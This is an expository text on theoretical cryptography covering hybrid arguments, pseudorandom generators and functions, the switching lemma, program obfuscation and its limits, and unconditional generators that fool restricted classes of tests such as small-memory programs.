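For a test with advantage 0.01 on a million-bit output, the theorem gives a predictor that is right with probability at least 1/2 + 10^−8 at some position. An observer needs on the order of 10,000 strings to confirm that the test works, but could need 10^16 to confirm that the predictor does better than chance.

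The predictor often does much better than this guarantee. The earlier example source produces eight-bit strings that are random except that positions 2, 3 and 6 together always contain an even number of ones. The test that checks for even parity in these positions outputs 1 with probability 1/2 on H_0 to H_5 and with probability 1 on H_6 to H_8, so the whole gap lies between H_5 and H_6. Bits 2 and 3 determine bit 6, so the predictor for bit 6 is always right.

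Another consequence is that the direction of prediction doesn't matter. Reversing a string is efficient, so a source looks random if and only if its reversal does. If no efficient algorithm can predict any bit from the earlier ones, none can predict any bit from the later ones either.

### What the lost factor costs

All three proofs turn an advantage of ε into one of ε/t. The factor of t doesn't matter asymptotically, because a negligible function multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible, but it does matter for a particular key length.

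Suppose the best attack on G_1 is to guess its k-bit seed, so that 2^60 guesses give an advantage of 2^(60−k). We want to stretch the seed to 2^20 bits, about a million, and guarantee that no attack using this much computation has advantage above 2^−40. The hybrid argument loses a factor of 2^20, so the advantage against G_1 must be at most 2^−60, which requires k = 120. Without that loss, k = 100 would be enough. In general, a chain of t steps adds log₂ t bits to the required seed length.

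The key must grow more when security increases more slowly with key length. If 2^60 steps gave an advantage of 2^(60 − k^(1/3)), the cube root of k would have to rise from 100 to 120, so the key would have to grow from 1,000,000 bits to 1,728,000. Growth of this general kind is realistic. Vadhan notes that the fastest known algorithm for factoring an n-bit number takes more than 2^(n^(1/3)) steps.

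The reduction also takes time, because the attacker has to run G_1 to build the rest of the hybrid. The University of Ottawa's *Computational Complexity Lecture 7* (2023) shows that if a circuit of size s computes G_1, and no circuit of size S has advantage above ε against it, then after d rounds no circuit of size S − (d − 1)s has advantage above dε. With d = 2^20 and s = 2^15, the subtracted term is about 2^35, which is tiny compared with S = 2^60.

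In these applications an attacker can gain the whole factor lost in the proof, so the extra 20 bits defend against a real attack. A lossy proof alone would not show that the longer generator is weaker. If 2^20 outputs of the AES generator are each made with a fresh 128-bit key, an attacker who guesses a key can compare its output with all of them at once. After 2^60 guesses, the chance of a match is about 2^−48, compared with 2^−68 for a single output. The same attack works on one long string from G, since a correct guess of any intermediate seed reproduces the output from that point on.

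### Where a chain breaks

A hybrid argument can fail because its chain has too many steps. Suppose source i outputs a single bit that is 1 with probability i/2^k. As i goes from 0 to 2^k, each step changes the distribution by only 2^−k, yet the first source always outputs 0 and the last always outputs 1. Replacing a function's truth table one entry at a time would have the same problem, so the proof for tree-based pseudorandom functions instead uses a chain whose length depends on the number of queries.

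Even in a chain of only k steps, the gap at each fixed step can be negligible while the two ends are easy to tell apart. Let H_i output 1 with probability (2^i − 1)/2^k. For any fixed i, the gap between H_i and H_(i+1) is 2^(i−k), which is negligible in k. But H_0 always outputs 0 and H_k almost always outputs 1. The last step, from H_(k−1) to H_k, has a gap of 1/2, and the bounds for fixed i miss it because its index grows with k. A proof therefore needs one negligible bound that covers every step. An attacker who picks a step at random provides this bound because the same algorithm handles every step.

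Other hybrid arguments fail because the attacker cannot build the hybrids. *Indistinguishability and Pseudo-Randomness* includes an exercise of this kind, on whether Z and Z′ must look the same next to X and Y together if they look the same next to each one separately. They need not. Let X and Z be independent random k-bit strings, let Y be their bitwise sum modulo 2, and let Z′ be a third random string, independent of the others. Next to X alone or Y alone, Z and Z′ are both independent random strings, but only Z is always the sum of X and Y. An attacker who receives X and either Z or Z′ cannot turn a test on all three strings into a test on two, because that would require Y, which depends on Z even when the attacker has Z′.

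Neighbouring hybrids can also be easy to tell apart. Suppose that G published its intermediate seeds along with its output bits. Replacing the first k + 1 bits with random ones would still be safe, because the original seed remains secret. The next replacement would not be safe, because a test could run G_1 on the published seed and compare the result with the bits that follow. The test would have an advantage of 1 − 2^−(k+1) at that step, however secure G_1 is.

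### Avoiding the loss

The lost factor matters most when the bound for a single step is weak. Fefferman and colleagues study tests that are constant-depth circuits, including some with gates that count modulo a fixed prime. For some of these circuits, the best hardness proofs only bound the advantage by around 1/√n on n-bit inputs. Over √n steps, the total bound grows to around 1, which is trivial. The same loss is an obstacle to better generators against tests with little memory.

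They show that no proof can avoid the hybrid argument's loss by using only the fact that a function is hard to predict. Suppose f reads a ten-bit block y and a longer block z. It outputs 0 if y is all zeros, and otherwise outputs h(z), where h is extremely hard to predict. An input paired with its value under f looks almost random, except that the value is always 0 when y is all zeros, which happens in one pair in 1,024 on average. A test for this flaw has an advantage of 1/2,048 on one pair, 0.63 on 2,048 pairs and over 0.99 on 10,000. The hybrid bound for 2,048 pairs is 1, less than twice what this test achieves, so there is little room for a better general bound. Marcussen and colleagues cite a theorem of Halevi and Rabin that replaces mδ with 1 − (1 − δ)^m, apart from a negligible term, and this test's advantage equals that formula exactly.

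To do better, Fefferman and colleagues use *resamplable* functions. For such a function, a simple random procedure turns any pair (x, b) into a new pair (x′, b′) in which x′ is uniformly random and b′ is correct exactly when b was. Parity, which is 1 if the input has an odd number of ones, is an example. The procedure adds a random string y to x bit by bit modulo 2 and adds the parity of y to b. It can choose the parity first and then pick a y that has it, so it never has to compute the parity of x or y.

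Suppose a test can distinguish m correct pairs from m pairs with random labels. Each random label is right or wrong with equal probability, so the test does at least as well on some fixed pattern of right and wrong labels as it does on average. An attacker who receives one pair can put independently resampled copies of it in the pattern's "wrong" positions and correct pairs everywhere else. The resulting list is entirely correct if the original label is right, and has the chosen pattern if it is wrong. The attacker therefore keeps the test's full advantage without going through the intermediate hybrids.

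The improvement is large for circuits with gates that count modulo an odd prime. With n = 10,000, the older argument covers roughly a hundred pairs, which adds a hundred bits to a million-bit seed. The new argument covers any polynomial number of pairs as n grows. For output length N, the seed shrinks from N − N^(1/3) bits to N − N/polylog(N), where polylog(N) is a power of log N. A modified version of the proof works for the majority function.

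Fefferman and colleagues also designed a generator that quantum computers can break. The hybrid loss was the only obstacle to proving that this generator fools constant-depth circuits. A proof would have given an oracle that lets quantum computers solve problems outside the polynomial hierarchy, a large family of classical problems that includes NP. Raz and Tal found such an oracle in 2018 by a different method.

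The loss remains a problem for researchers who want to remove randomness from algorithms by running them on every seed of a generator. Doron, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2026) report in *Pseudorandomness Beating the Hybrid Argument for Insensitive Algorithms* that the standard way to get m pseudorandom bits from a hard function needs a function that is hard for circuits of size m³. The seed is then at least 3 · log₂ m bits long, so for m = 1,000,000 there are at least 10^18 seeds to run. For a restricted class of algorithms, they reduce the number of seeds to about m^1.01, or little more than a million, assuming that certain functions are hard for circuits of nearly the largest possible size.

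These algorithms must be *insensitive*, meaning that if a string of random bits leads to a correct answer, flipping one of its bits at random almost always leaves the answer correct. For the shortest seeds, if flipping some single bit repairs a bad string (one that leads to a wrong answer), many other single flips must repair it too. If such an algorithm errs rarely enough on truly random bits, few of the generator's strings lead it to a wrong answer, even if the generator's output doesn't look random to every test.

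The proof replaces Yao's predictor, which may have only a tiny advantage over guessing at one position, with one that works at many positions. Suppose the algorithm errs on every string the generator outputs. The new predictor sees all but one randomly chosen bit of such a string and guesses the missing bit. It starts from the two possible completions and flips the same random bits in both until the algorithm is right on one and wrong on the other. The completion on which the algorithm stays wrong longer is more likely to be the original string, so the predictor chooses it. For insensitive algorithms that err on few strings, this predictor is right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/16.

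Doron and colleagues do not know whether insensitivity is necessary, but they prove a lower bound on the size of predictors that use the algorithm only as a black box. If the algorithm errs on 2^r of the 2^m possible strings, a predictor that succeeds at a fraction ε of the positions must have size at least ε · m · r. Yao's predictor needs to succeed at only one position, so it can be about as small as the test it uses without violating this bound.

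## Pseudorandom functions and black-box queries

The tests described so far read a complete string. Many systems, such as a chip that encrypts whatever block it receives, instead answer questions one at a time. The full list of answers may have 2^128 entries, and an attacker sees only the ones they ask for. Pseudorandom functions extend indistinguishability to this situation. Goldreich and colleagues defined these functions in a paper that begins with a challenge from Alan Turing. He had written a small program for a computer in Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he "would defy anyone" to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number.

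### The oracle game

Let F_s be a function that takes n-bit inputs and depends on a secret key s. A tester faces an *oracle*, a device that answers queries without showing how it computes the answers. In one version of the game, the oracle answers each query x with F_s(x) for a random key s. In the other, it answers with R(x), where R is drawn uniformly from all functions with the same input and output lengths. The tester D may choose each query after seeing the earlier answers, and finally outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is

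| Pr(D outputs 1 with F_s) − Pr(D outputs 1 with R) |.

The family of functions F_s is pseudorandom if anyone who holds s can compute F_s(x) efficiently and every efficient tester has only a negligible advantage.

If a function XORs its input with the key, a tester can use two distinct queries to distinguish it from a random function. For any key, the XOR of the two answers equals the XOR of the two inputs, whereas a random function with n-bit outputs satisfies this equation with probability 2^−n.

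Nobody could write down R for 128-bit inputs and outputs, because its truth table has 2^135 bits. The game doesn't require the full table, since the oracle can generate a random output for each new input and repeat its earlier answer whenever the tester queries the same input again. No tester could distinguish this from a table chosen in advance.

Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, give message authentication as the most natural application. Alice and Bob share a secret key s, and Alice sends each message m with the tag F_s(m), which Bob recomputes. A forger may see the tags of many messages of their choice, but must then produce the tag of a new one. If the function were truly random, a guess at a 128-bit tag would be right with probability 2^−128. An efficient forger who did noticeably better against F_s would be a successful tester, because their success would distinguish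 F_s from a random function.

### Building the tree

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali built a pseudorandom function from any generator G that doubles the length of a k-bit seed. G_0(v) and G_1(v) denote the left and right halves of G's output on seed v. The key s is at the root of a binary tree, and a node with string v has a left child with string G_0(v) and a right child with string G_1(v). The input bits give a path from the root, with 0 for left and 1 for right, and the function's value is the string at the leaf where the path ends.

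For the input 010, we go left from s to G_0(s), then right to G_1(G_0(s)), then left again, so

F_s(010) = G_0(G_1(G_0(s))).

With three-bit strings, suppose G maps 101 to 011100, 011 to 110001, and 001 to 111010. If the key is 101, the first step takes the left half of 011100, which is 011. The second takes the right half of 110001, which is 001. The third takes the left half of 111010, so F_101(010) = 111. (Three-bit seeds are far too short for security, of course.)

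A tree for 128-bit inputs has 2^128 leaves, but computing one leaf takes only 128 runs of G and doesn't require storing the others.

All inputs must have the same length. If the oracle also accepted two-bit inputs, a tester could query F_s(01) and apply G_0 to the answer to compute F_s(010) without querying it. In the example, F_101(01) = 001 and G_0(001) = 111, so F_101(010) = 111.

A one-way function yields a pseudorandom generator, which in turn yields a pseudorandom function. The converse also holds, so pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do.

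### The proof by levels

The proof is a hybrid argument that replaces the tree one level at a time, since replacing the truth table entry by entry would take too many steps. In the hybrid H_i, every node at depth i has an independent random string, and the oracle computes everything below that depth with G. H_0 is the real function, because the root has a random key. In H_n the leaves are random, so H_n is a random function.

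Suppose no efficient test has advantage above ε against G, and consider a tester D that makes q queries. In H_i, the strings at depth i + 1 come in pairs, each the output of G on a random seed, whereas in H_(i+1) they are all random. That level may have a huge number of nodes, but D's q queries pass through at most q pairs.

An attacker on G can therefore turn D into a test on q samples. The attacker receives q strings of 2k bits, either all from G or all truly random. Whenever a query of D reaches a new node at depth i, the attacker gives the two halves of the next unused string to the node's children and runs G the rest of the way down. D is then querying H_i if the strings came from G and H_(i+1) if they were random. By the theorem on many samples, D's advantage in distinguishing H_i from H_(i+1) is at most qε. There are n levels, so its advantage against the whole tree is at most nqε.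 *The Goldreich-Goldwasser-Micali Construction*, a short set of notes from Stanford, gives the same bound.

For 128-bit inputs and 2^32 queries, the factor nq is 2^39, which adds 39 bits to the required seed length if guessing the seed is the best attack on G. The attacker's running time also matters, because the attacker has to keep track of which string it gave to which node. Bogdanov and Rosen note that a simple circuit for this has size proportional to nq², which is around 2^71 here, far more than the 2^60 steps allowed to attackers in the earlier key-length example. A computer with random-access memory can look up old entries much faster, so the choice of machine model has a large effect on what the theorem guarantees at a fixed key length.

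### Two limits on what queries reveal

Suppose someone takes a function that the tester knows completely and changes its value at one secret input, chosen at random from 2^128 possible inputs. If the tester makes q different queries, it hits that input with probability q/2^128, which is about 3 · 10^−27 for 10^12 queries. At 10^12 queries a second, the tester would need about 5 · 10^18 years for an even chance of finding it.

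Cleverness doesn't help. Until a query hits the altered input, every answer is one the tester could have predicted, so the answers only rule out inputs already tried. Nor does computing power, since the bound counts queries and ignores the work done between them. (It does assume that each query is a single ordinary input. A quantum computer that could query many inputs in superposition would need about 2^64 queries, by Grover's search algorithm.)

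Random queries detect common alterations much more easily than rare ones. If a fraction δ of all inputs has changed, q random queries miss every changed input with probability (1 − δ)^q, so about 3/δ queries find one with 95 percent probability. If 10^12 random queries find no altered input, the tester can be 95 percent confident that δ is below 3 · 10^−12, but around 10^27 inputs could still be altered.

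A pseudorandom function, by contrast, withstands queries because an efficient tester has no feasible way to find the secret key, even though every answer carries information about it. As with the AES generator, two 128-bit answers are enough for a tester with unlimited time to recognise a function with a 128-bit key almost every time. An efficient tester can still fail after collecting a billion answers.

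Bogdanov and Rosen put the same point in terms of machine learning. A set of random examples proportional in size to the key length contains enough information to learn F_s almost perfectly, but no efficient algorithm can learn it. If one could, a tester could distinguish F_s from a random function by training the algorithm on some of the oracle's answers and checking its prediction of another, since on a random function the prediction would be no better than a guess.

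More computing time would let a tester distinguish a pseudorandom function from a random one, but it would not help the tester find the one input where a function has been altered. More queries would eventually find that input, though they give an efficient tester almost no help in detecting a pseudorandom function.

### Telling functions from permutations

A tester can tell two oracles apart by querying them if their differences show up often enough. A block cipher such as AES is a permutation for each key, because otherwise nobody could decrypt. A random function, unlike a permutation, sometimes gives the same output for two different inputs.

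Consider a random function and a random permutation on n-bit blocks, and a tester who makes q different queries. The random function's i-th answer repeats one of the i − 1 earlier ones with probability at most (i − 1)/2^n. As long as no answer repeats, the two oracles behave identically. Adding these probabilities for i = 1 to q bounds the tester's advantage by

q(q − 1)/2^(n+1).

This is the *switching bound*.

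The older standard DES uses 64-bit blocks. At q = 2^32, the bound is almost exactly 1/2, and the test that outputs 1 when two answers agree has an advantage of about 0.39. This test needs 34 gigabytes of answers and a program to sort them. For 128-bit blocks, the bound at the same number of queries is 2^−65, or about 3 · 10^−20, and a repeated answer becomes likely only around 2^64 queries.

This success requires no weakness in the cipher, and unlimited computing time would not improve on the bound. Memory can matter, though. *PRP/PRF Switching Lemma*, a set of online notes, gives a bound on the order of √(Sq/2^n) for a tester that has S bits of memory and sees the q answers as a stream. With 2^40 bits of memory (about 137 gigabytes) and 2^64 answers on 128-bit blocks, the bound is roughly 2^−12. It is this low because the tester no longer has most earlier answers stored when a repeat arrives.

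### What reading the code adds

All of this concerns *black-box access*, in which the tester can only query the function and observe its outputs. With *white-box access*, the tester can also read the program. If the key is written plainly in the code, a pseudorandom function then loses its protection, because the tester can compute F_s on any input and compare. An auditor who has a neural network's weights also has white-box access.

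Having a function's code can also make it easy to find inputs with a particular output. An efficient tester limited to queries will almost never find an input that a pseudorandom function with long outputs maps to all zeros. Goldreich's *The GGM Construction does NOT yield Correlation Intractable Function Ensembles* shows that for some generators, anyone with a description of the tree function can find such an input easily.

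A tester with the code of both the original and the altered function can run them on a proposed input to check whether they differ there, so finding such an input is an NP problem. If P equalled NP, a tester with this white-box access could always find the change efficiently. A tester limited to queries would still need about 2^127 of them for an even chance of finding it. Hiding one altered input from a tester who can read the code therefore requires an unproved assumption, even though hiding it from a query-only tester does not.

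### Why perfect obfuscation is impossible

An *obfuscator* rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. Ideally, the rewritten program would be a *virtual black box*, meaning that an efficient tester who can only query the program could compute anything that an efficient reader can compute from the rewritten code. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first presented in 2001, that no obfuscator achieves this for all programs, even if the obfuscator only has to hide one yes-or-no fact.

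The proof uses two programs that share random k-bit secrets α and β. Program C outputs β on the input α and zeros on every other input. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Someone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can run D on C and get a 1. If we replace C with a program Z that always outputs zeros, the same procedure gives a 1 only if β is all zeros, which has probability 2^−k.

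A tester cannot tell the two cases apart by making queries. C and Z differ only at α, which the tester hits with probability q/2^k. Querying D doesn't help, because D outputs 0 unless the tester submits a program that maps the unknown α to the unknown β. The argument doesn't depend on the obfuscator's quality, because any program, unlike an oracle, is a text that can be given to another program as input.

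Barak and colleagues combine C and D into a single program, with an extra input bit that selects between them. The reader splits it again and runs one half on the other. This works for programs that accept inputs of any length, but a circuit has a fixed input length, and the obfuscated C may be too long to fit in D's input. They therefore have D provide encryptions of the bits of α and carry out logical operations on encrypted bits. The reader can then simulate C on α gate by gate without seeing α, and D reveals α if the result is an encryption of β.

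This version assumes that one-way functions exist, but an efficient obfuscator would itself yield a one-way function, so the impossibility of efficient obfuscators needs no assumption. The construction also yields functions that no efficient tester can distinguish from random ones by queries alone, although anyone can extract a function's key from any program that computes it. Barak and colleagues show that even constant-depth circuits with threshold gates can compute such functions, under standard assumptions such as the hardness of factoring.

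They call their counterexample somewhat contrived. It rules out a general method of obfuscation, but it doesn't show that any particular useful program is impossible to obfuscate. At the opposite extreme, a function that an efficient algorithm can learn exactly from queries is trivial to obfuscate, because one can publish the program the learner produces, which contains nothing that queries would not reveal.

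### What indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees

Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, their obfuscated versions must be computationally indistinguishable. For example, (x + y)² − (x − y)² and 4xy are the same polynomial. If their circuits are padded to the same size and then obfuscated, no efficient reader could tell which formula the programmer started from.

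Converting every program to a standard form would achieve this perfectly. The standard form could be the alphabetically first circuit of the given size that computes the same function, but finding that circuit appears infeasible. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, describe the goal as a "pseudocanonical form", which is to a true standard form what pseudorandom bits are to random ones.

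The definition applies directly only to programs that compute the same function, but it implies that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator O hides as much as any other method can, apart from an increase in program size. Suppose another obfuscator O′ hides some fact about a circuit C. If we pad C with idle gates until it is as large as O′(C), the two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, so applying O to each gives indistinguishable results. Applying O to O′(C) is efficient processing of O′(C), so it cannot reveal what O′(C) hides. Therefore O applied to the padded C hides it too. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) credits Goldwasser and Rothblum with the proof that, for efficient obfuscators, hiding as much as any other method is equivalent to indistinguishability obfuscation.

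This weak-looking promise can hide a secret, such as the input α in a password checker that outputs 1 on α and 0 on all other inputs. *A New Approach to Arguments of Quantum Knowledge* (2025) derives obfuscation for functions of this kind from an indistinguishability obfuscator and one-way functions that never map two inputs to the same value, both with subexponential hardness. For a random α, the argument takes three steps, given a generator G that doubles the length of its seed and never maps two seeds to the same output.

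We first change the obfuscated checker so that it compares G(x) with the stored string G(α) instead of comparing x with α. The function stays the same, so no efficient reader can detect the change. We then replace G(α) with a truly random string, which is also undetectable because G is a pseudorandom generator. That string is almost certainly not an output of G, so the program now outputs 0 on every input. Finally, we replace it with a program of the same size that simply outputs 0. No efficient reader can therefore tell the obfuscated checker from an obfuscated program that accepts no password.

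The proof depends on α being unpredictable. A reader can run the code on every word in a dictionary, without the limit on attempts that a server could impose.

### What the constructions assume

*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave the first construction whose security follows from the hardness of problems that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. It used four assumptions, and Jain, Lin and Sahai had reduced these to three by 2022. The first is that solving linear equations over a prime field is hard when a small random fraction of the equations are wrong. The second is that pseudorandom generators exist in which each output bit depends on a constant number of seed bits. The third concerns groups with a *bilinear map*, an operation that allows one multiplication of hidden exponents. All three must hold in a strong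 form, where efficient attackers have at most a subexponentially small advantage.

The bilinear assumption fails against quantum computers, which would break the construction in polynomial time. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) report that one line of replacements either lacks a proof from a self-contained assumption or uses new lattice assumptions that later attacks undermined. Hsieh, Jain and Lin, in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, propose another assumption after similar weaknesses appeared in earlier ones. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, try to narrow the problem by asking whether obfuscating pseudorandom functions is enough, assuming a standard lattice problem is hard. As of August 2026, according to *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable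 Assumptions* (2026), no known construction from well-founded assumptions resists quantum attacks.

The other obstacle is program size. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* describes earlier constructions for Boolean formulas in which a formula of size s grew to about s^10.92, later improved to s^5. Even at s^5, a formula of size 1,000 would become a program of size around 10^15, ignoring constant factors. Newer constructions handle general circuits and, in some structured cases, grow only with the secret part of the program, but Jain and colleagues still list an implementable scheme as an open problem.

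### When white-box access defeats hiding

Reading the code is certain to help if every program for the function reveals the secret, as with the pair C and D. The password checker is C with a one-bit output, yet its secret can stay hidden from someone who reads all its code, if the assumptions hold. C is exposed because the reader also has D, a second program that uses the same secret, so whether a secret is safe can depend on what other code the reader has.

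Suppose a company hides an identifying mark in a program without changing what the program computes. Barak and colleagues show that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator would remove any usable trace of the mark. The marked program and an unmarked one padded to the same size compute the same function, so no efficient procedure can tell their obfuscated versions apart. This includes the company's own detector, even with white-box access to the code. The argument does not apply to a mark that changes the program's output on a secret input, and obfuscation might even protect such a mark.

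With today's software, people who can read an obfuscated program's code have usually been able to break the obfuscation. Jain and colleagues report that a 2021 contest for practical obfuscation methods received 97 obfuscated programs, and that attackers broke all of them before the contest ended.

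## Fooling restricted classes of tests

An unproved assumption is needed to show that a generator fools every efficient test, but if the tests are weak enough, we can prove without any such assumption that a generator fools all of them. This proof applies only to that class of tests, so a generator that fools the class perfectly may still fail a very simple test outside it.

### Two sources with one flaw each

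A program tosses two coins to get bits x and y, then outputs the three bits x, y, x⊕y, where ⊕ is addition modulo 2. As with the earlier program with an even number of ones in three positions, a test that reads only two of these bits has advantage 0, while a test that adds all three has advantage 1/2.

Suppose we want to fool every *parity test*, which adds a fixed set of bits modulo 2. Let u and v be random 64-bit strings, and output u, v and their inner product u·v, the sum modulo 2 of the products u_i v_i. A parity that leaves out the last bit is a sum of independent coin tosses, so it is 0 exactly half the time. A parity that includes the last bit has the form

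a·u ⊕ b·v ⊕ u·v = (u ⊕ b)·(v ⊕ a) ⊕ a·b,

where a and b mark the positions it reads in u and v. The strings u ⊕ b and v ⊕ a are also random and independent. If u ⊕ b is all zeros, which has probability 2^−64, their inner product is always 0. Otherwise it is 0 exactly half the time. The *bias* of a parity is the difference between its probabilities of being 0 and 1, which here is 2^−64, and the test's advantage is half of that. But a quadratic test, which computes u·v and compares it with the last bit, has advantage 1/2.

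The order of the bits can matter too. A test that reads the string once from left to right, with 20 bits of memory, has an advantage of at most 2^−23, because 20 bits cannot record enough about u before v arrives. If the source instead sends u_1, v_1, u_2, v_2 and so on, a test can detect the flaw with two bits of memory, one for the current bit of u and one for the running total.

### Small-bias sources

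A source has *small bias* if every parity of its output bits has bias at most ε. Naor and Naor showed in 1990 that a seed of length proportional to log n + log(1/ε) is enough for n output bits. A simple construction by Alon, Goldreich, Håstad and Peralta uses a finite field with 2^m elements, each written as an m-bit string. The seed is a pair of random field elements x and y, and output bit i is the inner product of x^i with y, for i from 0 to n − 1.

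A parity test adds the output bits at some set of positions. The sum equals the inner product of p(x) with y, where p(x) is the sum of the corresponding powers of x. If p(x) is not zero, the inner product is 0 for exactly half of all y. Since p has degree below n, it has fewer than n roots, so the bias is less than n/2^m. With m = 60 and n = 2^20, a 120-bit seed gives about a million output bits, and every parity of them has bias below 2^−40.

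Small bias also protects against tests that read only a few bits, because any function of k bits is a weighted sum of parities of subsets of those bits. The statistical distance between any k output bits and k truly random bits is at most ½ · 2^(k/2) · ε. For ten bits and ε = 2^−40, the bound is 2^−36.

Yet a fast program can recognise this source. In a field with 2^60 elements, x^60 is a sum of lower powers of x, so each output bit is a fixed linear combination of the 60 bits before it. The standard Berlekamp–Massey algorithm can find this rule from the first 120 bits, and the program can then predict the rest. Small bias does not prevent this because the program chooses which bits to add after looking at the sample, whereas a parity test has to fix them in advance.

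Adding independent copies of a source helps against tests of higher degree. If we add two copies of the inner-product source bit by bit, the quadratic test that succeeds against one copy computes u·v′ ⊕ u′·v, where u′ and v′ come from the second copy, and this has a bias of only 2^−128. Viola proved in 2008 that the sum of d independent small-bias sources fools every polynomial of degree d modulo 2, with error at most 16 · ε^(1/2^(d−1)). This bound weakens quickly as d grows. For ε = 2^−40, it is 2^−16 at degree 2 and 2^−6 at degree 3, and from degree 5 it exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee.

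### k-wise independence and shallow circuits

The bits of a source are *k-wise independent* if any k of them are jointly uniform. For example, if x and y are independent uniform bits, then x, y, x⊕y are 2-wise independent. To generate n k-wise independent bits, we can choose a random polynomial of degree below k over a field with n elements (for n a power of two), evaluate it at every point and output one bit of each value. For any k points and any k values, exactly one polynomial of degree below k takes those values at those points, so any k of the evaluations are independent and uniform. The seed consists of the polynomial's k coefficients, which take k · log₂ n bits, or 2,000 bits for n = 2^20 and k = 100.

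By definition, tests that read at most k bits have no advantage against such a source. More surprisingly, k-wise independence also fools *constant-depth circuits*, which can read every bit. These circuits have NOT gates and a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, with any number of inputs per gate. Linial and Nisan conjectured this result in 1990. Bazzi proved it for two layers in 2007, and Braverman for any fixed number in 2009. Braverman showed that a circuit with m gates and depth d has advantage at most ε if k is at least log(m/ε) raised to a power of order d².

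His proof uses polynomials with real coefficients. When the variables are bits, a polynomial of degree at most k is a sum of terms that each depend on at most k bits, so its average is the same on a k-wise independent source as on truly random bits. If a circuit's output always lies between two such polynomials whose averages differ by at most ε, then its acceptance probability lies between those two averages for both sources, and its advantage is at most ε.

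For example, suppose k is 20 and a circuit outputs the AND of 40 bits. Its output always lies between 0 and the product of the first 20 bits. That product averages 2^−20 on both sources, so the circuit's advantage is at most 2^−20.

For deeper circuits, Braverman combined two older approximations. Razborov and Smolensky had found low-degree polynomials that agree with the circuit on nearly all inputs but can take huge values on the rest. Linial, Mansour and Nisan had found low-degree polynomials that have a small mean squared error but may not be exactly right on any input. Braverman observed that another small constant-depth circuit can recognise the inputs on which the Razborov–Smolensky polynomial is wrong. He approximated this second circuit with a Linial–Mansour–Nisan polynomial and used it to suppress the huge values.

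The k needed to fool a circuit must grow with the circuit's size. Suppose the first 20 bits of a string are random except that their sum is always even, and all later bits are random. The string is 19-wise independent, but a two-layer circuit can detect the flaw with 2^19 AND gates, one for each 20-bit pattern with an even sum. A test that reads the string from left to right can detect it by storing only its position and one bit for whether the running sum is even.

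Braverman's bound is also too large to use at practical lengths. His exponents are higher than 5 even for two layers. For a million-bit string, log₂ n is about 20, and 20^5 is already 3.2 million, more than the length of the string.

### Nisan's generator against small memory

A small-memory test reads its sample once, from left to right, and stores at most S bits at a time. We can draw it as a *read-once branching program*, a diagram with up to 2^S states at each position and two arrows out of each state, one for a 0 and one for a 1. Keeping track of the position does not count toward S, so S limits only what the test stores about the bits it has read.

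Halfway through the sample, such a test has kept at most S bits of information about the first half. The second half therefore doesn't have to be independent of the first. It only has to look independent to an observer who remembers S bits. Nisan's 1990 generator achieves this by reusing the same random block through hash functions. The seed consists of an m-bit block x and some random functions h_1, h_2, ... of the form h(z) = az + b over a field with 2^m elements. With two functions, the output is

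x, h_1(x), h_2(x), h_1(h_2(x)).

Each additional function doubles the output by repeating the whole procedure from a new starting block. With t functions, a seed of m + 2mt bits gives 2^t blocks.

To see why this works, consider one doubling and fix three states p, q and r. Let A be the set of blocks that take the test from p to q, and B the set that take it from q to r. If the two halves were independent, the test would go from p through q to r with probability equal to the product of the densities of A and B. For a random h, the fraction of blocks z with z in A and h(z) in B is, on average, exactly this product. The values of h at any two points are independent, so Chebyshev's inequality shows that the fraction is almost always close to its average. We then add up the errors over all states and doublings.

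Against a test with 40 bits of memory, blocks of 320 bits and 20 functions are enough to keep the advantage below 2^−19. The seed has 13,120 bits and the output has more than 335 million. A test with a few thousand bits of memory can detect the same generator almost every time. Every odd-numbered block z is followed by h_1(z), so the test can solve for a and b from two such pairs and check them against a third. A truly random string passes this check with probability about 2^−320.

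The generator can also derandomise algorithms that use little memory, because such an algorithm is itself a small-memory test of its coin tosses. We run the algorithm on the generator's output for every seed and take the majority answer. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, states that any randomised algorithm using R random bits and space S, at least logarithmic in the input length n, can be replaced by a deterministic one using space of order S · log R. This is of order log² n when S is of order log n and R is polynomial in n. Trying every seed takes more than polynomial time, but Nisan later found a version that takes polynomial time and still uses space of order log² n. It chooses the hash functions one by one and checks each against the algorithm's transitions, so it needs access to the program.

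### From a hard function to a generator

Katz contrasts these results with those for algorithms limited only in time, where every known non-trivial method of removing randomness depends on an unproved assumption. The standard approach, which Nisan and Wigderson introduced in 1988, turns a function that is hard to compute into a generator.

The assumption differs from the ones used in cryptography. A cipher must run in less time than its attackers can spend trying to break it. When we remove randomness from an algorithm, we run the generator ourselves and can let it run longer than the algorithm it has to fool. The function f can therefore take time exponential in its input length ℓ to compute, as long as no circuit below a certain size can predict f noticeably better than by guessing.

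The generator applies f to many overlapping parts of the seed. For a small example, arrange 25 seed bits in a 5 × 5 grid. There are 125 polynomials of degree at most 2 modulo 5, and the graph of each one picks one position in every column. Two different polynomials agree in at most two columns, so any two of these five-bit selections share at most two bits. Applying a five-bit function f to every selection turns 25 bits into 125. (No five-bit function is hard, so the example only illustrates the design.)

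Suppose a test can distinguish the generator's output from random bits. By the hybrid argument, a predictor can then guess some output bit from the earlier ones with a small advantage. We fix all the seed bits outside the selection for that output bit to values that preserve the predictor's average success. Only five bits remain free, and each earlier output depends on at most two of them. A four-entry table can therefore replace each earlier computation of f, which turns the predictor into a small circuit that predicts f better than the assumed hardness of f allows.

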